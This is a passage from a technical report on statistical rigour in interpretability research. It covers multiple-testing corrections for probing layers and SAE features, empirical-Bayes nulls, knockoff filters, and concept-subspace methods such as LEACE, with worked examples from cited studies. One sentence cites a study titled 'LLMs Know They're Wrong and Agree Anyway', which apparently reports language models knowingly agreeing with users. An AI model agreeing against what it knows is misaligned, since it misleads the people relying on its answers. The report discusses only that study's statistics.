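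If there are too few sentences for separate training, validation and test sets, the researcher can choose the layer separately within the training part of each cross-validation fold. The chosen layer may differ between folds. The resulting accuracy describes the whole procedure of picking a layer and probing it, so it doesn't support a claim about any particular layer.

### Counting the search in a Gemma 4 study

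A researcher without fresh data can still get a valid p-value by repeating the search inside each permutation. Bektursun (2026) did this in *Borrowed Geometry* for 192 attention heads in six layers of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text.

Bektursun scored each head by how strongly it attended to matching words in 95 English sentences. Of the 192 heads, 38 scored at least 1.5 times the average. Bektursun then connected the same layers to a small trained interface for four tasks without language, such as copying bits and adding binary numbers. He switched off each head in turn to see how much the errors increased. Four heads that were among the two most important for at least one task were also among the 38. The probability that four heads picked at random would all be among the 38 is 0.0013.

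But Bektursun could have used a different score or cut-off. The permutation tests shuffled the scores among the heads 10,000 times, and each version of the test allowed more choices than the last.

| Choices repeated in each shuffle | p-value |
|---|---|
| The matching-word score, top 38 heads | 0.0013 |
| The best of three scores, top 38 heads | 0.0013 |
| The matching-word score, the best of the top 30, 38 or 50 heads | 0.0037 |
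| The best of three scores and three cut-offs | 0.0133 |

Accounting for the whole search made the p-value ten times as large, but it stayed below 0.05. The second row is puzzling because choosing among three scores should raise the p-value there about as much as it does between the third and fourth rows.

The test also doesn't account for how the study chose which heads to name. Five heads ranked first or second on at least one task, but the study named only the four that scored highly on matching words. The fifth ranked 114th. The named heads were therefore certain to be among the 38, and a fair test would calculate the probability that at least four of the five would be. Bektursun reports this probability as 0.006, but that figure doesn't account for the search over scores and cut-offs. Allowing for three scores raises it to as much as 0.017, and also allowing for a top-50 cut-off raises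 it to about 0.05. Bektursun says that the cut-off was fixed in advance, which favours the lower figure. The overlap may well be real, but the evidence is weaker than 0.0133 suggests.

### Testing the winner on the same data

Selective inference offers a way to test the best layer without new data. It calculates how high the winner's score would tend to be given that it won. Suppose the scores of the layers are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 where there is no effect. If the best score is z₁ and the second best is z₂, then

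p = P(Z ≥ z₁) / P(Z ≥ z₂)

where Z is a standard normal variable. The denominator is there because a layer with a score below z₂ would not have won. If the best score is 3.0 and the next is 1.0, p = 0.00135/0.159 = 0.009. If the next is 2.9, p = 0.00135/0.00187 = 0.72. Bonferroni's method over 20 layers gives p = 0.027 in both cases.

The selective test gives 0.72 because it depends only on how far the top score is above the score it had to beat, and here that margin is just 0.1. Two high scores are still better evidence than one that some layer carries the concept, but this test doesn't measure that. Neighbouring layers usually have similar scores, so the test will often have little power in probing studies. Their scores are also not independent, which the formula would need to account for. A held-out set is simpler and usually better if there are enough data.

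Neufeld and colleagues nevertheless argue for guarantees that hold whichever candidate wins. They simulated one candidate with a true value of 4 and others with a true value of 0, all measured with a standard deviation of 1, and calculated Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals for the winner. The intervals contained the winner's true value in 98% of all simulations, but in only 81% of those where the wrong candidate won. A researcher who picks the wrong layer is therefore more likely to overstate how good it is. Sample splitting also gives the stronger guarantee, because the choice of layer doesn't affect the test data.

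### Which tests belong in the same family?

All these corrections depend on m, so the researcher has to decide which tests to count. A sensible rule is to include every test that could have produced the finding. If the researcher would have reported any concept that was decodable at any layer, all 400 tests belong in the family, including those for concepts the researcher later dropped. If the researcher named one concept and one layer in advance, that test can go uncorrected, and the other 399 are exploratory.

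With the Benjamini–Hochberg method, researchers can exploit this choice, even by accident, by including tests that are certain to succeed. If ten such tests, such as probes for whether a sentence contains a question mark, are added to the ten from the start of this example, their p-values will be near zero. The p-value of 0.041 then moves from rank 7 of 10 to rank 17 of 20, and its threshold rises from 0.035 to 0.0425. That result becomes significant, although nothing about the test has changed. The Bonferroni threshold falls to 0.0025, which leaves only one of the original ten results significant.

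Splitting the tests into small families can instead produce too many false findings. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that controlling the FDR separately in several families also controls it overall if the families are large and each contains some real effects. Suppose a researcher treats each of the 20 concepts as a separate family of 20 layers, and the network encodes none of the concepts. Each family has up to a 5% chance of producing a false finding. If the concepts are independent, the chance that at least one family does so is up to 64%. Since every finding in this example is false, the overall FDR is also up to 64%.

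Many studies treat the tests for every combination of conditions in their experiment as one family. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tested three kinds of intervention in six language models and corrected the 18 tests together. Fourteen were significant at an FDR of 5%. The paper attributes two of the four non-significant results to a baseline rate already at its ceiling. Tests that cannot show an effect still add to the number of tests and make the correction stricter. A researcher can leave them out, but only if the decision depends on the baseline and not on the result of the intervention.

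False discovery rate (FDR) correction does little when most p-values are small. *ProactBench* (2026) tested 36 correlations between benchmark scores in 16 models. Thirty-three were significant before correction, all 33 remained significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg method, and 26 remained significant under Holm's. With 33 of 36 p-values below 0.05, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for the 33rd-smallest is 0.0458, so that method could hardly remove anything.

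*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 headline results about how three models for tabular data work. All 30 remained significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%. The researchers call this correction "a weak sieve" for so many small p-values, and consider their Holm and Bonferroni corrections within smaller groups of tests more informative.

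The check was even weaker than that, because the method compares the largest p-value in a list with 0.05 itself. If every p-value is already below 0.05, as in a list of results already declared significant, the method keeps all of them. The correction is meaningful only if the list also includes the tests that found no significant effect. The paper is unclear about whether its list does. The tests it itemises add up to 33, not 30, and include perturbations that had no significant effect.

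## How can thousands of candidate features be screened?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can produce far more candidates than the 400 tests in the last example. Its encoder turns each activation into a long list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each nonzero feature by its own fixed direction and adding the results. Even an SAE for a small language model may have 32,768 features. A researcher looking for politeness features will expect most of them to be irrelevant, and can use the irrelevant ones to learn what scores look like when there is no effect.

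### The two-group model

Suppose the researcher gives each feature a z-score for its association with politeness. In theory, the scores of irrelevant features follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, treats such a collection of scores as a mixture of two groups. A share p₀ of the features is irrelevant and has scores with density f₀(z), and the rest have scores with density f₁(z). The overall density is

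f(z) = p₀ f₀(z) + (1 − p₀) f₁(z)

The local false discovery rate is the probability that a feature with score z is irrelevant:

fdr(z) = p₀ f₀(z) / f(z)

The researcher doesn't need to know f₁, because the histogram of all the scores gives an estimate of f.

Efron applies this to a comparison of gene activity in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy men. Of the 6,033 genes, 17 had scores between 3.1 and 3.3. With p₀ estimated at 0.93, about 2.68 unaffected genes should score in that range, so the local rate there is 2.68/17 = 0.16. A smoothed estimate of f gives 0.24.

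Efron reports the 51 genes with a local false discovery rate of at most 0.2. The Benjamini–Hochberg method at 10%, which applies to the list as a whole, gives 60. If the proportion of unaffected genes, p₀, is 0.93, about 422 genes are affected, and most of them have scores too small to distinguish from those of unaffected genes. A feature screen may therefore miss many relevant features.

### Estimating the null from the bulk

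The theoretical f₀ can be wrong. Efron describes a breast cancer study that compared 3,226 genes between patients with one of two mutations. The scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5, and even the central peak of the histogram was much too wide. He fits a normal curve to this peak, assuming that most scores near zero come from unaffected genes. At a 10% false discovery rate, the Benjamini–Hochberg method found 107 genes with the theoretical null and none with the fitted null. In an HIV study, where the peak was too narrow, switching to the fitted null raised the number from 22 to 180.

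Unmeasured differences between patients and correlations between samples can widen the peak. Correlations between genes can widen or narrow it. Shuffling the patients' labels did not reveal the problem in the breast cancer data, because the shuffled scores had a standard deviation close to 1.

Sentence length could have a similar effect on SAE features. If many features depend slightly on length, and polite sentences tend to be longer, the features' politeness scores will spread out more than the theory predicts. A null fitted to the bulk of the scores includes this extra spread. But a feature that depends strongly on length will still stand out and look like a politeness feature.

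The method fails when many features carry a little signal. Suppose every feature has a real effect, and these effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Adding independent noise with the same standard deviation gives the scores a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The fitted null has this same width, so the researcher detects none of the features even though all of them are relevant.

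Fitting the null to the data may be acceptable if small effects are uninteresting. In one of Efron's models, 90% of the true effects lie close to zero and 10% lie around 2.5. The local false discovery rate from the fitted null closely matched the probability that an effect was below 1.5. In practice, the null hypothesis had changed from "no association" to "no more association than usual". A fitted null therefore suits a search for the few best features, but it can't support a claim that the other features carry no information about the concept.

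Roquain and Verzelen (2019), in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, showed that for n independent tests with a normal null, the approach can match the Benjamini–Hochberg method with the true null only if the number of real effects is of smaller order than n/log n. With 32,768 features, n/log n is about 3,150, or roughly 10% of the features. This is not an exact limit, because the theorem concerns growth rates, but Roquain and Verzelen also call the usual practice questionable when around 10% of the tests have real effects.

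### Screening random directions

Janik and Sankaran (2022), in *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, used the local rate to look for concept directions without collecting example images for each concept. They trained a network with 20 hidden units to sort points in a square into three classes: a disc in the middle, the area above it and the area below it. They drew 500 random directions in the 20-dimensional activation space. For each direction and class, they calculated TCAV's sensitivity at 2,000 points. Sensitivity is how fast the class probability changes along the direction.

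They used the standard deviation of the sensitivities as the test statistic and fitted a null to the bulk of the 500 values. They had considered computing a p-value for each direction by comparing its TCAV score with those of other random directions, but this would have required a new set of random directions for every test. Some directions also had positive sensitivity at every point in the class, which made the p-values degenerate. For the upper and lower classes, most directions with a low local rate corresponded to vertical movement in the square, which crosses the boundary between these classes. The directions with a low local rate for the disc were more varied.

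The result makes sense, but the 500 directions may not contain an irrelevant group. If C is the covariance matrix of the gradients of the class probability, the standard deviation for a direction v is √(vᵀCv), which varies smoothly with v. Almost every random direction overlaps slightly with the directions that matter, so a low local rate shows only that a direction is unusually influential compared with other random directions. Janik and Sankaran present the method as exploratory, which seems right.

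### Comparing each feature with a synthetic copy

Testing features one at a time can also give a feature a high score just because it is correlated with a relevant one. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced Model-X knockoffs, which instead test the null hypothesis that a feature provides no information about the label once all the other features are known. The method has four steps.

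1. Build a synthetic copy, or knockoff, of every feature without using the labels. Swapping any feature with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged.
2. Train one model to predict the label from the features and the copies together.
3. Score each feature by the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight: Wⱼ = |bⱼ| − |b̃ⱼ|.
4. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ q, where q is the target false discovery rate. Keep the features that score at least t.

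An irrelevant feature is as likely to fall below its copy by a given margin as to exceed it by that margin. The number of scores at or below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant features scored t or higher.

A knockoff copy must keep the feature's correlations with other features, which a shuffled copy would lose. Suppose feature A is active on "please", and feature B is often active along with A but adds no information about politeness. Shuffling B would break its link with A, so the real B would predict politeness better than the shuffled version. A knockoff of B is as correlated with A as B is, so B has no advantage over it.

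The simplest case is a single normal feature x with mean 0 and variance 1. Its copy can be

x̃ = (1 − s)x + √(2s − s²) · noise

where the noise is also standard normal. The copy has the same variance as x and a correlation of 1 − s with it. A larger s makes the two easier to tell apart, which gives the test more power. Strong correlations between features force s to be small.

Suppose 12 SAE features have these scores for politeness: 3.1, 2.6, 2.2, 1.9, 1.5, 1.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, −0.2, −0.5 and −0.9. The table shows some possible thresholds.

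| Threshold t | Scores at or above t | Scores at or below −t | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 2 | 3/9 = 33% |
| 0.6 | 8 | 1 | 2/8 = 25% |
| 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 2/6 = 33% |
| 1.2 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 = 17% |

With a target of 20%, the threshold is 1.2 and the method selects six features. With a target of 10%, it selects none, because the added 1 requires any selection to include at least ten features.

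### The 129 sentiment features

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The task was to tell positive from negative film-review sentences in SST-2. To have enough data to estimate correlations, Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences and kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of them. At most 11 features could have scored at least as far below zero as the threshold was above it, because (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3% and 12 such features would give 10.1%.

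Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The 75% figure does not follow, because a relevant feature can miss the threshold, as most of the affected genes did in the prostate study. Of the 512 scores, 180 were zero or negative. Irrelevant features should have positive and negative scores equally often, which suggests that at most about 360 features, or 70%, are irrelevant.

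Some of the supporting evidence is also weak. The selected features had an average score 5.4 times the average size of the rejected ones, but Enkhbayar selected them for their high scores. Selecting the top 25% of normal noise would give a ratio of about 2. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the sentences used to train it. With 1,024 inputs (the 512 features and their copies), a least-squares classifier could fit random labels for 4,096 sentences with about 72% accuracy. The paper also describes features with strongly negative scores as misleading, but the method relies on irrelevant features getting such scores by chance.

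### Are the selected features real?

The 10% guarantee depends on the copies having the right distribution. Candès and colleagues assume the researcher knows the features' distribution, though they report preliminary evidence that an estimate can be good enough. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution with the same correlations as the features. But SAE features have many zeros and a tail of positive values. The feature with the third-highest score was active on only 5.2% of inputs. A normal copy of it would almost never be exactly zero and would often be negative, so swapping the two would change the distribution.

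This mismatch can cause false discoveries that more data won't remove. Suppose sentiment depends on whether feature A is active but not on how strongly. Feature B is active on exactly the same sentences as A, but its strength is unrelated to A's. B adds no information about sentiment once A is known, but it still improves a linear model's predictions, because the model can only multiply A's strength by a weight, and that doesn't fully capture whether A is active. B's normal copy has the right correlation with A but isn't zero whenever A is, so it helps less, and B consistently scores higher than its copy. A researcher could measure how often such errors occur by keeping the real features, generating artificial labels from a known subset of them, and counting the false selections.

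Even with perfect copies, knockoffs test only for association with the label. If the network in the politeness example stores only length, an SAE might have one feature that is active on long sentences. Knockoffs should select this feature because it predicts politeness and no other feature makes it redundant, and the selection would be a correct discovery under the method's null hypothesis. Adding measured length to the features would help, because the SAE's length feature would then provide no further information about politeness.

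The result also depends on which features are in the list. A selected feature may merely be correlated with one of the 32,256 that Enkhbayar left out. Enkhbayar claims to separate real computational patterns from spurious correlations, but the evidence supports only an association with the label, and Enkhbayar acknowledges in the limitations section that such an association need not be causal.

Replacing the label with the model's own output does not solve the problem. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, point out that the output is a fixed function of all the model's inputs, so changing any input changes the output at least slightly and the null hypothesis of no relation is always false. They instead replace a feature with a plausible random value, run the model again, and test whether the original output was unusually high. Their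 faster version does this once per feature and applies the knockoff threshold to the changes in output. They proved that it controls the false discovery rate when the features or test statistics are independent. Their experiments tested parts of a model's input, such as regions of an image, not SAE features.

### SAE features in random networks

An SAE can find features that look meaningful even in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B describe each one from examples that activated it. The same model then used the description to judge where the feature was active in other text. In many settings, these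 judgements were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. Accuracy was near chance in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector.

Random networks respond consistently to each token, so an SAE can find features that are active on a single token, and these are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spread across tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in random ones. The SAEs had therefore found different kinds of features in trained and random models, but the description scores did not distinguish them. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, interpretability researchers including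 Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks accepted the results but attributed them partly to the scoring method.

Another search did distinguish trained from untrained networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the activation dimensions, without an SAE. None of 175 features reached the required score of 0.75 in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in an untrained Mistral 7B. Average scores were between 0.60 and 0.68 in the untrained models and between 0.76 and 0.84 in the trained ones.

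In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the SAE but left the trained network unchanged. They used SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B and, for each concept, trained a probe on the single feature that best separated the classes. At one sparsity setting, the probes averaged 0.70 accuracy with an ordinary SAE. The average was the same when the decoder's directions were random and fixed, and 0.65 when the encoder's directions were random and fixed. The random encoder is the stricter comparison because the encoder determines which inputs activate a feature.

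Korznikov and colleagues explain that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. A correction for multiple tests would not remove these matches, though. With 4,000 examples, the best of 73,728 pure-noise features would have an accuracy of only about 53%. A random encoder's features do better because they combine activations that contain information about the concept, and they would still predict the label in new data. Knockoffs could also select such features, and the selection would be correct under the knockoff null hypothesis. To show that training the SAE mattered, Enkhbayar would have needed to run the same screen on an SAE with a random encoder.

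### Would another SAE find the same features?

The selected features also depend on the random seed used to initialize the SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The SAEs shared 30% of their features. The guarantee for the 129 sentiment features therefore applies to one SAE, and another seed could give a different list.

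Some features are less stable than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features had matches in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable features were active less often, and many responded to surface patterns such as fragments of words. Removing the unstable features had little effect on how well the SAE reconstructed the activations.

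The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they spanned similar subspaces in different SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE divides the same region of activation space into different directions. If so, the subspace is more reproducible than any single feature in it.

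## Which subspace represents a concept?

The unstable SAE features spanned a reproducible subspace, but that subspace had no label. Even when a researcher has labels, such as polite and rude, standard methods can choose different subspaces from the same activations. The methods also differ in how much of the concept they miss and how much unrelated information they capture.

### Orthogonal and oblique projections

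Splitting an activation h into a concept part and a remainder requires a subspace and a projection onto it. A projection is a matrix Q that maps every vector into the subspace and leaves vectors already there unchanged, so Q² = Q. The concept part is Qh and the remainder is h − Qh.

Two projections onto the same subspace can give different coordinates for the same activation. Suppose activations have two numbers and the subspace is the horizontal axis. An orthogonal projection moves each point vertically onto the axis, so (3, 2) becomes (3, 0), with a remainder of (0, 2). An oblique projection moves each point along a slanted line instead. The one that sends (h₁, h₂) to (h₁ − 0.8h₂, 0) turns (3, 2) into (1.4, 0), with a remainder of (1.6, 2).

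The formula VVᵀh from the start of this report is the orthogonal projection.

### Five ways to choose a subspace

*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) compared five methods developed for different purposes. In the table, m_k is the average activation of class k, Σ_w is the covariance of the activations within classes, Σ_b is the covariance of the class averages, and z_k is 1 for examples of class k and 0 for others.

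| Method | Subspace | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | Span of the weights w_k in a logistic regression, where the probability of class k is proportional to exp(w_k·h + b_k) | Orthogonal |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | Span of the leading eigenvectors of Σ_w⁻¹Σ_b | Orthogonal |
| Class means | Span of the averages m_k | Orthogonal |
| Cross-covariance | Span of the vectors Cov(h, z_k) | Orthogonal |
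| LEACE | The same span as cross-covariance | Oblique |

LDA finds directions in which the class averages are far apart compared with the spread within each class. With two classes, it finds one direction, Σ_w⁻¹(m₁ − m₀). Logistic regression finds nearly the same direction if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and there are enough data.

Cov(h, z_k) equals the share of examples in class k times the difference between the class mean m_k and the overall mean. The cross-covariance method therefore finds the subspace spanned by the differences between class means, which for two classes is the single direction m₁ − m₀.

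LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) comes from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*. It first whitens the activations, which means multiplying them by a matrix W that gives them equal variance in every direction and no correlations. It then projects orthogonally onto the whitened cross-covariance and reverses the whitening:

Q = W⁻¹UUᵀW

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the whitened cross-covariance. With two classes, c = Cov(h, z) and Σ as the covariance of all the activations, this simplifies to

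Q = c(cᵀΣ⁻¹) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

The direction Σ⁻¹c is the LDA direction, so LEACE measures the concept with the LDA weights but subtracts it along the difference in means.

### An example with correlated noise

Suppose an activation has two numbers, h₁ = p + e₁ and h₂ = e₂, where p is +1 for polite sentences and −1 for rude ones. The noise terms e₁ and e₂ each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference in means lies along the first axis.

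Alone, h₂ contains no information about politeness, but it helps a classifier estimate the noise in h₁. The combination h₁ − 0.8h₂ has the same politeness signal as h₁ and a noise variance of only 0.36, so the best classifier weights point along (1, −0.8). LEACE gives Qh = (h₁ − 0.8h₂, 0), the oblique projection from the earlier example.

| Method | Concept part depends on | Accuracy from it | Remainder depends on | Accuracy from it |
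|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, orthogonal | h₁ | 84% | h₂ | 50% |
| Classifier weights, orthogonal | h₁ − 0.8h₂ | 95% | 0.8h₁ + h₂ | 68% |
| LEACE, oblique | h₁ − 0.8h₂ | 95% | h₂ | 50% |

The classifier's direction is the best one for reading politeness, but the class averages still differ after it is removed, so another probe can still reach 68% accuracy. Removing the difference-in-means direction leaves no politeness signal for another probe to use, but projecting orthogonally onto that direction gives a noisy reading of politeness. LEACE works well for both reading and removing politeness. It also changes the activations less than orthogonally projecting out the difference in means, with an average squared change of 1.36 compared with 2.

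### When can a linear probe learn nothing?

Belrose and colleagues proved that linear probes can do no better than a constant prediction exactly when every class has the same average activation. This holds for any convex loss, such as the log loss of logistic regression. A linear probe's average output for a class equals its output at that class's average activation. With a convex loss, replacing each output in a class with the class's average output never increases the average loss. If the classes' average activations are equal, this replacement gives every example the same output, so a constant prediction does at least as well as the probe.

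To erase a concept in this sense, a researcher must remove every direction in which the class averages differ, but can choose how the removal affects the rest of the activation. LEACE minimises the average squared change. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) removes the same directions but instead preserves the activations' covariance with a second label.

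An older method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a classifier, removes the direction of its weights, and repeats. As in the example, each removal can leave part of the concept behind, so the method may need many rounds. Belrose and colleagues used it to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's activations. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, and a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

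### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

Naowarat and colleagues evaluate a subspace with four measures, two for the concept itself and two for another concept, such as sentence length in a study of politeness.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy on the concept from Qh | As high as from the whole activation |
| Leakage | Accuracy on the concept from h − Qh | As low as always guessing the most common class |
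| Purity | Error rate on the other concept from Qh | As high as always guessing its most common class |
| Interference | Error rate on the other concept from h − Qh | As low as from the whole activation |

They use one set of data to estimate the subspace, a second to train linear probes and a third to test them. The ideal values matter when interpreting the results, since a subspace can have low leakage simply because the concept was hard to decode from the whole activation.

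### Gender and profession in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues first applied the measures to short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. BERT turned each biography into a single vector. For each concept's subspace, purity and interference refer to the other concept. All values are percentages.

| Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
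| Gender, classifier weights | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender, cross-covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| *Gender, ideal* | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession, classifier weights | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession, LDA | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession, cross-covariance | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
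| *Profession, ideal* | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

The classifier's gender direction predicts gender almost perfectly, but so does the rest of the representation. Removing the classifier's direction was hardly more effective than removing a random direction, which gave a leakage of 99.1%.

For profession, LEACE matches LDA on retention and purity, and nearly matches cross-covariance on leakage and interference. This follows from the formulas, because LEACE's concept part contains the same weighted sums of the activation as LDA's, and its remainder lacks the same directions as the cross-covariance remainder. In each pair, one version is a reversible linear transformation of the other, so a linear probe can adapt to any other difference.

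Purity depends heavily on the projection. LEACE and cross-covariance use the same profession subspace, but a probe misclassifies gender 26.6% of the time with LEACE's projection and only 0.8% of the time with the orthogonal one. The orthogonal projection also captures variation in gender that lies along the profession directions, much as h₁ contained noise that h₂ could cancel.

Whether two concepts appear to overlap also depends on which concept's subspace the researcher tests. The gender subspace looks cleanly separated from profession, partly because its single dimension can hardly distinguish 28 professions. But the profession subspace contains information about gender, and removing that subspace with LEACE raises the error in predicting gender from 0.9% to 15.1%.

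### Phones and speakers in HuBERT

The second experiment used layer 11 of HuBERT, a speech model, to study 39 speech sounds (phones) and speaker identity. Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspaces from recordings of 40 speakers, then trained and tested the probes on 40 others. Each speaker subspace had 40 dimensions. The last column gives the purity of the speaker subspace, measured as the error rate on phones.

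| Method | Phone retention | Phone leakage | Speaker retention | Speaker leakage | Speaker purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 57.9 | 87.6 | 7.5 | 77.4 | 42.3 |
| Classifier weights | 87.0 | 85.6 | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 |
| LDA | 82.5 | 86.0 | 48.8 | 63.6 | 88.3 |
| Class means | 76.6 | 29.6 | 18.1 | 54.3 | 38.7 |
| Cross-covariance | 76.6 | 29.6 | 18.0 | 54.4 | 39.4 |
| LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 |
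| *Ideal* | 87.8 | 7.8 | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 |

LEACE again combines LDA's retention with cross-covariance's low leakage. Its phone subspace retains most of the information about phones, although the 29.6% leakage is well above the 7.8% from guessing. No method found a good speaker subspace. The best retention was 48.9%, compared with 79.9% from the whole activation, and a probe could still identify the speaker in more than half of the test recordings after any of these subspaces was removed.

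Earlier studies used class means and found that phone and speaker subspaces in speech models were roughly perpendicular. Here, a phone probe had a lower error rate on the speaker subspace from class means (38.7%) than on a random subspace (42.3%). Two subspaces can therefore be close to perpendicular even when one contains plenty of information about the other's concept. For every method, removing either subspace did little damage to the other concept, so interference was close to ideal.

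### Two subspaces can retain the same concept

BERT's gender results are possible because the activations contain the same information more than once. Suppose a network stores politeness twice, as h₁ = p + e₁ and h₂ = p + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise with standard deviations 0.3 and 0.6. A probe on h₁ is right almost 100% of the time, and a probe on h₂ is right 95% of the time. The two axes are perpendicular, and each retains nearly all the information about politeness.

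A researcher who checks only retention could accept either axis as the politeness direction. The measured angle between politeness and a sentiment direction might then depend entirely on which axis the method returned. Naowarat and colleagues therefore recommend also checking leakage before drawing conclusions about a concept's geometry.

Requiring low leakage narrows the choice, because the subspace must then contain the differences between class means. In the example, the difference lies along the diagonal (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves h₁ − h₂, in which politeness cancels. But zero leakage does not determine the projection. In the earlier example with correlated noise, LEACE and the orthogonal projection use the same axis and both have zero leakage, but their concept parts predict politeness with 95% and 84% accuracy, respectively.

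### Why LEACE leaks on new data

LEACE makes the class averages exactly equal in the data used to fit it, but they will differ slightly in new data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the concept's signal is strong, the squared distance left between the whitened class averages is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of fitting examples.

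With two equally common classes and n fitting examples, the estimated difference in means has a sampling variance of 4/n in each whitened dimension. LEACE removes the estimated direction instead of the true one, which leaves a squared distance of about 4d/n between the class means in d dimensions. The best possible linear probe would have an accuracy of roughly Φ(√(d/n)) on new data, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With 768 dimensions, this is about 61% for 10,000 fitting examples and 53.5% for 100,000. A real probe would usually do worse because it has to learn the remaining direction from limited data.

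He, Li and colleagues measured this leakage on photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. After LEACE, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and 0.538 to 0.554 on new photographs. Small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903, because a nonlinear probe can tell the classes apart even when their averages are equal.

Another difficulty with HuBERT is that the new recordings come from different speakers, whose voices may differ along other directions. When Naowarat and colleagues estimated the speaker subspace from the same data they used to train the probes, leakage fell to chance. Using more speakers and more dimensions also reduced leakage, but lowered purity somewhat.

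Fitting LEACE on all the data before splitting it is not a solution, because it can push held-out accuracy below chance, as confound regression on the whole dataset did in a study by Snoek and colleagues.

### Measuring information with the model's own predictions

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes four similar criteria that do not need a probe. They measure information using a language model's probabilities for the next word. For example, if the concept is whether a verb is singular or plural, they measure how much information each part of the activation contains about the number of the verb the model would produce.

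| Criterion | What it requires | Closest measure above | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The remainder has no information about the concept | Low leakage | 0.64 |
| Encapsulation | The concept part has all the information about the concept | High retention | 0.50 |
| Containment | Once the concept is known, the concept part has no further information about the next word | High purity | 0.77 |
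| Stability | Once the concept is known, the remainder has all the other information about the next word | Low interference | 0.83 |

Each result is a ratio with an ideal value of 1. Containment and stability are broader than purity and interference because they cover everything that affects the next word, not just one other concept. Naowarat and colleagues use "containment" differently, to mean high retention combined with low leakage.

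Guerner and colleagues differ mainly in how they treat correlated features. In one of their examples, a model uses only two verb forms, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30% of the time. Suppose one direction in its activations represents the verb's number and another represents which verb it is. Removing the number direction is the right way to erase number. But "go" always occurs in the singular and "walk" in the plural, so the verb direction still reveals the number completely. By an ordinary measure, all 0.88 bits of information about number remain, and removing them would require erasing the verb as well.

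Guerner and colleagues break this correlation in the activations.

1. Take the concept part of an activation from one context.
2. Take the remainder from another context, chosen independently.
3. Add the two and calculate the model's probabilities for the next word.
4. Repeat this for many concept parts, and measure how much the remainder alone says about the concept.

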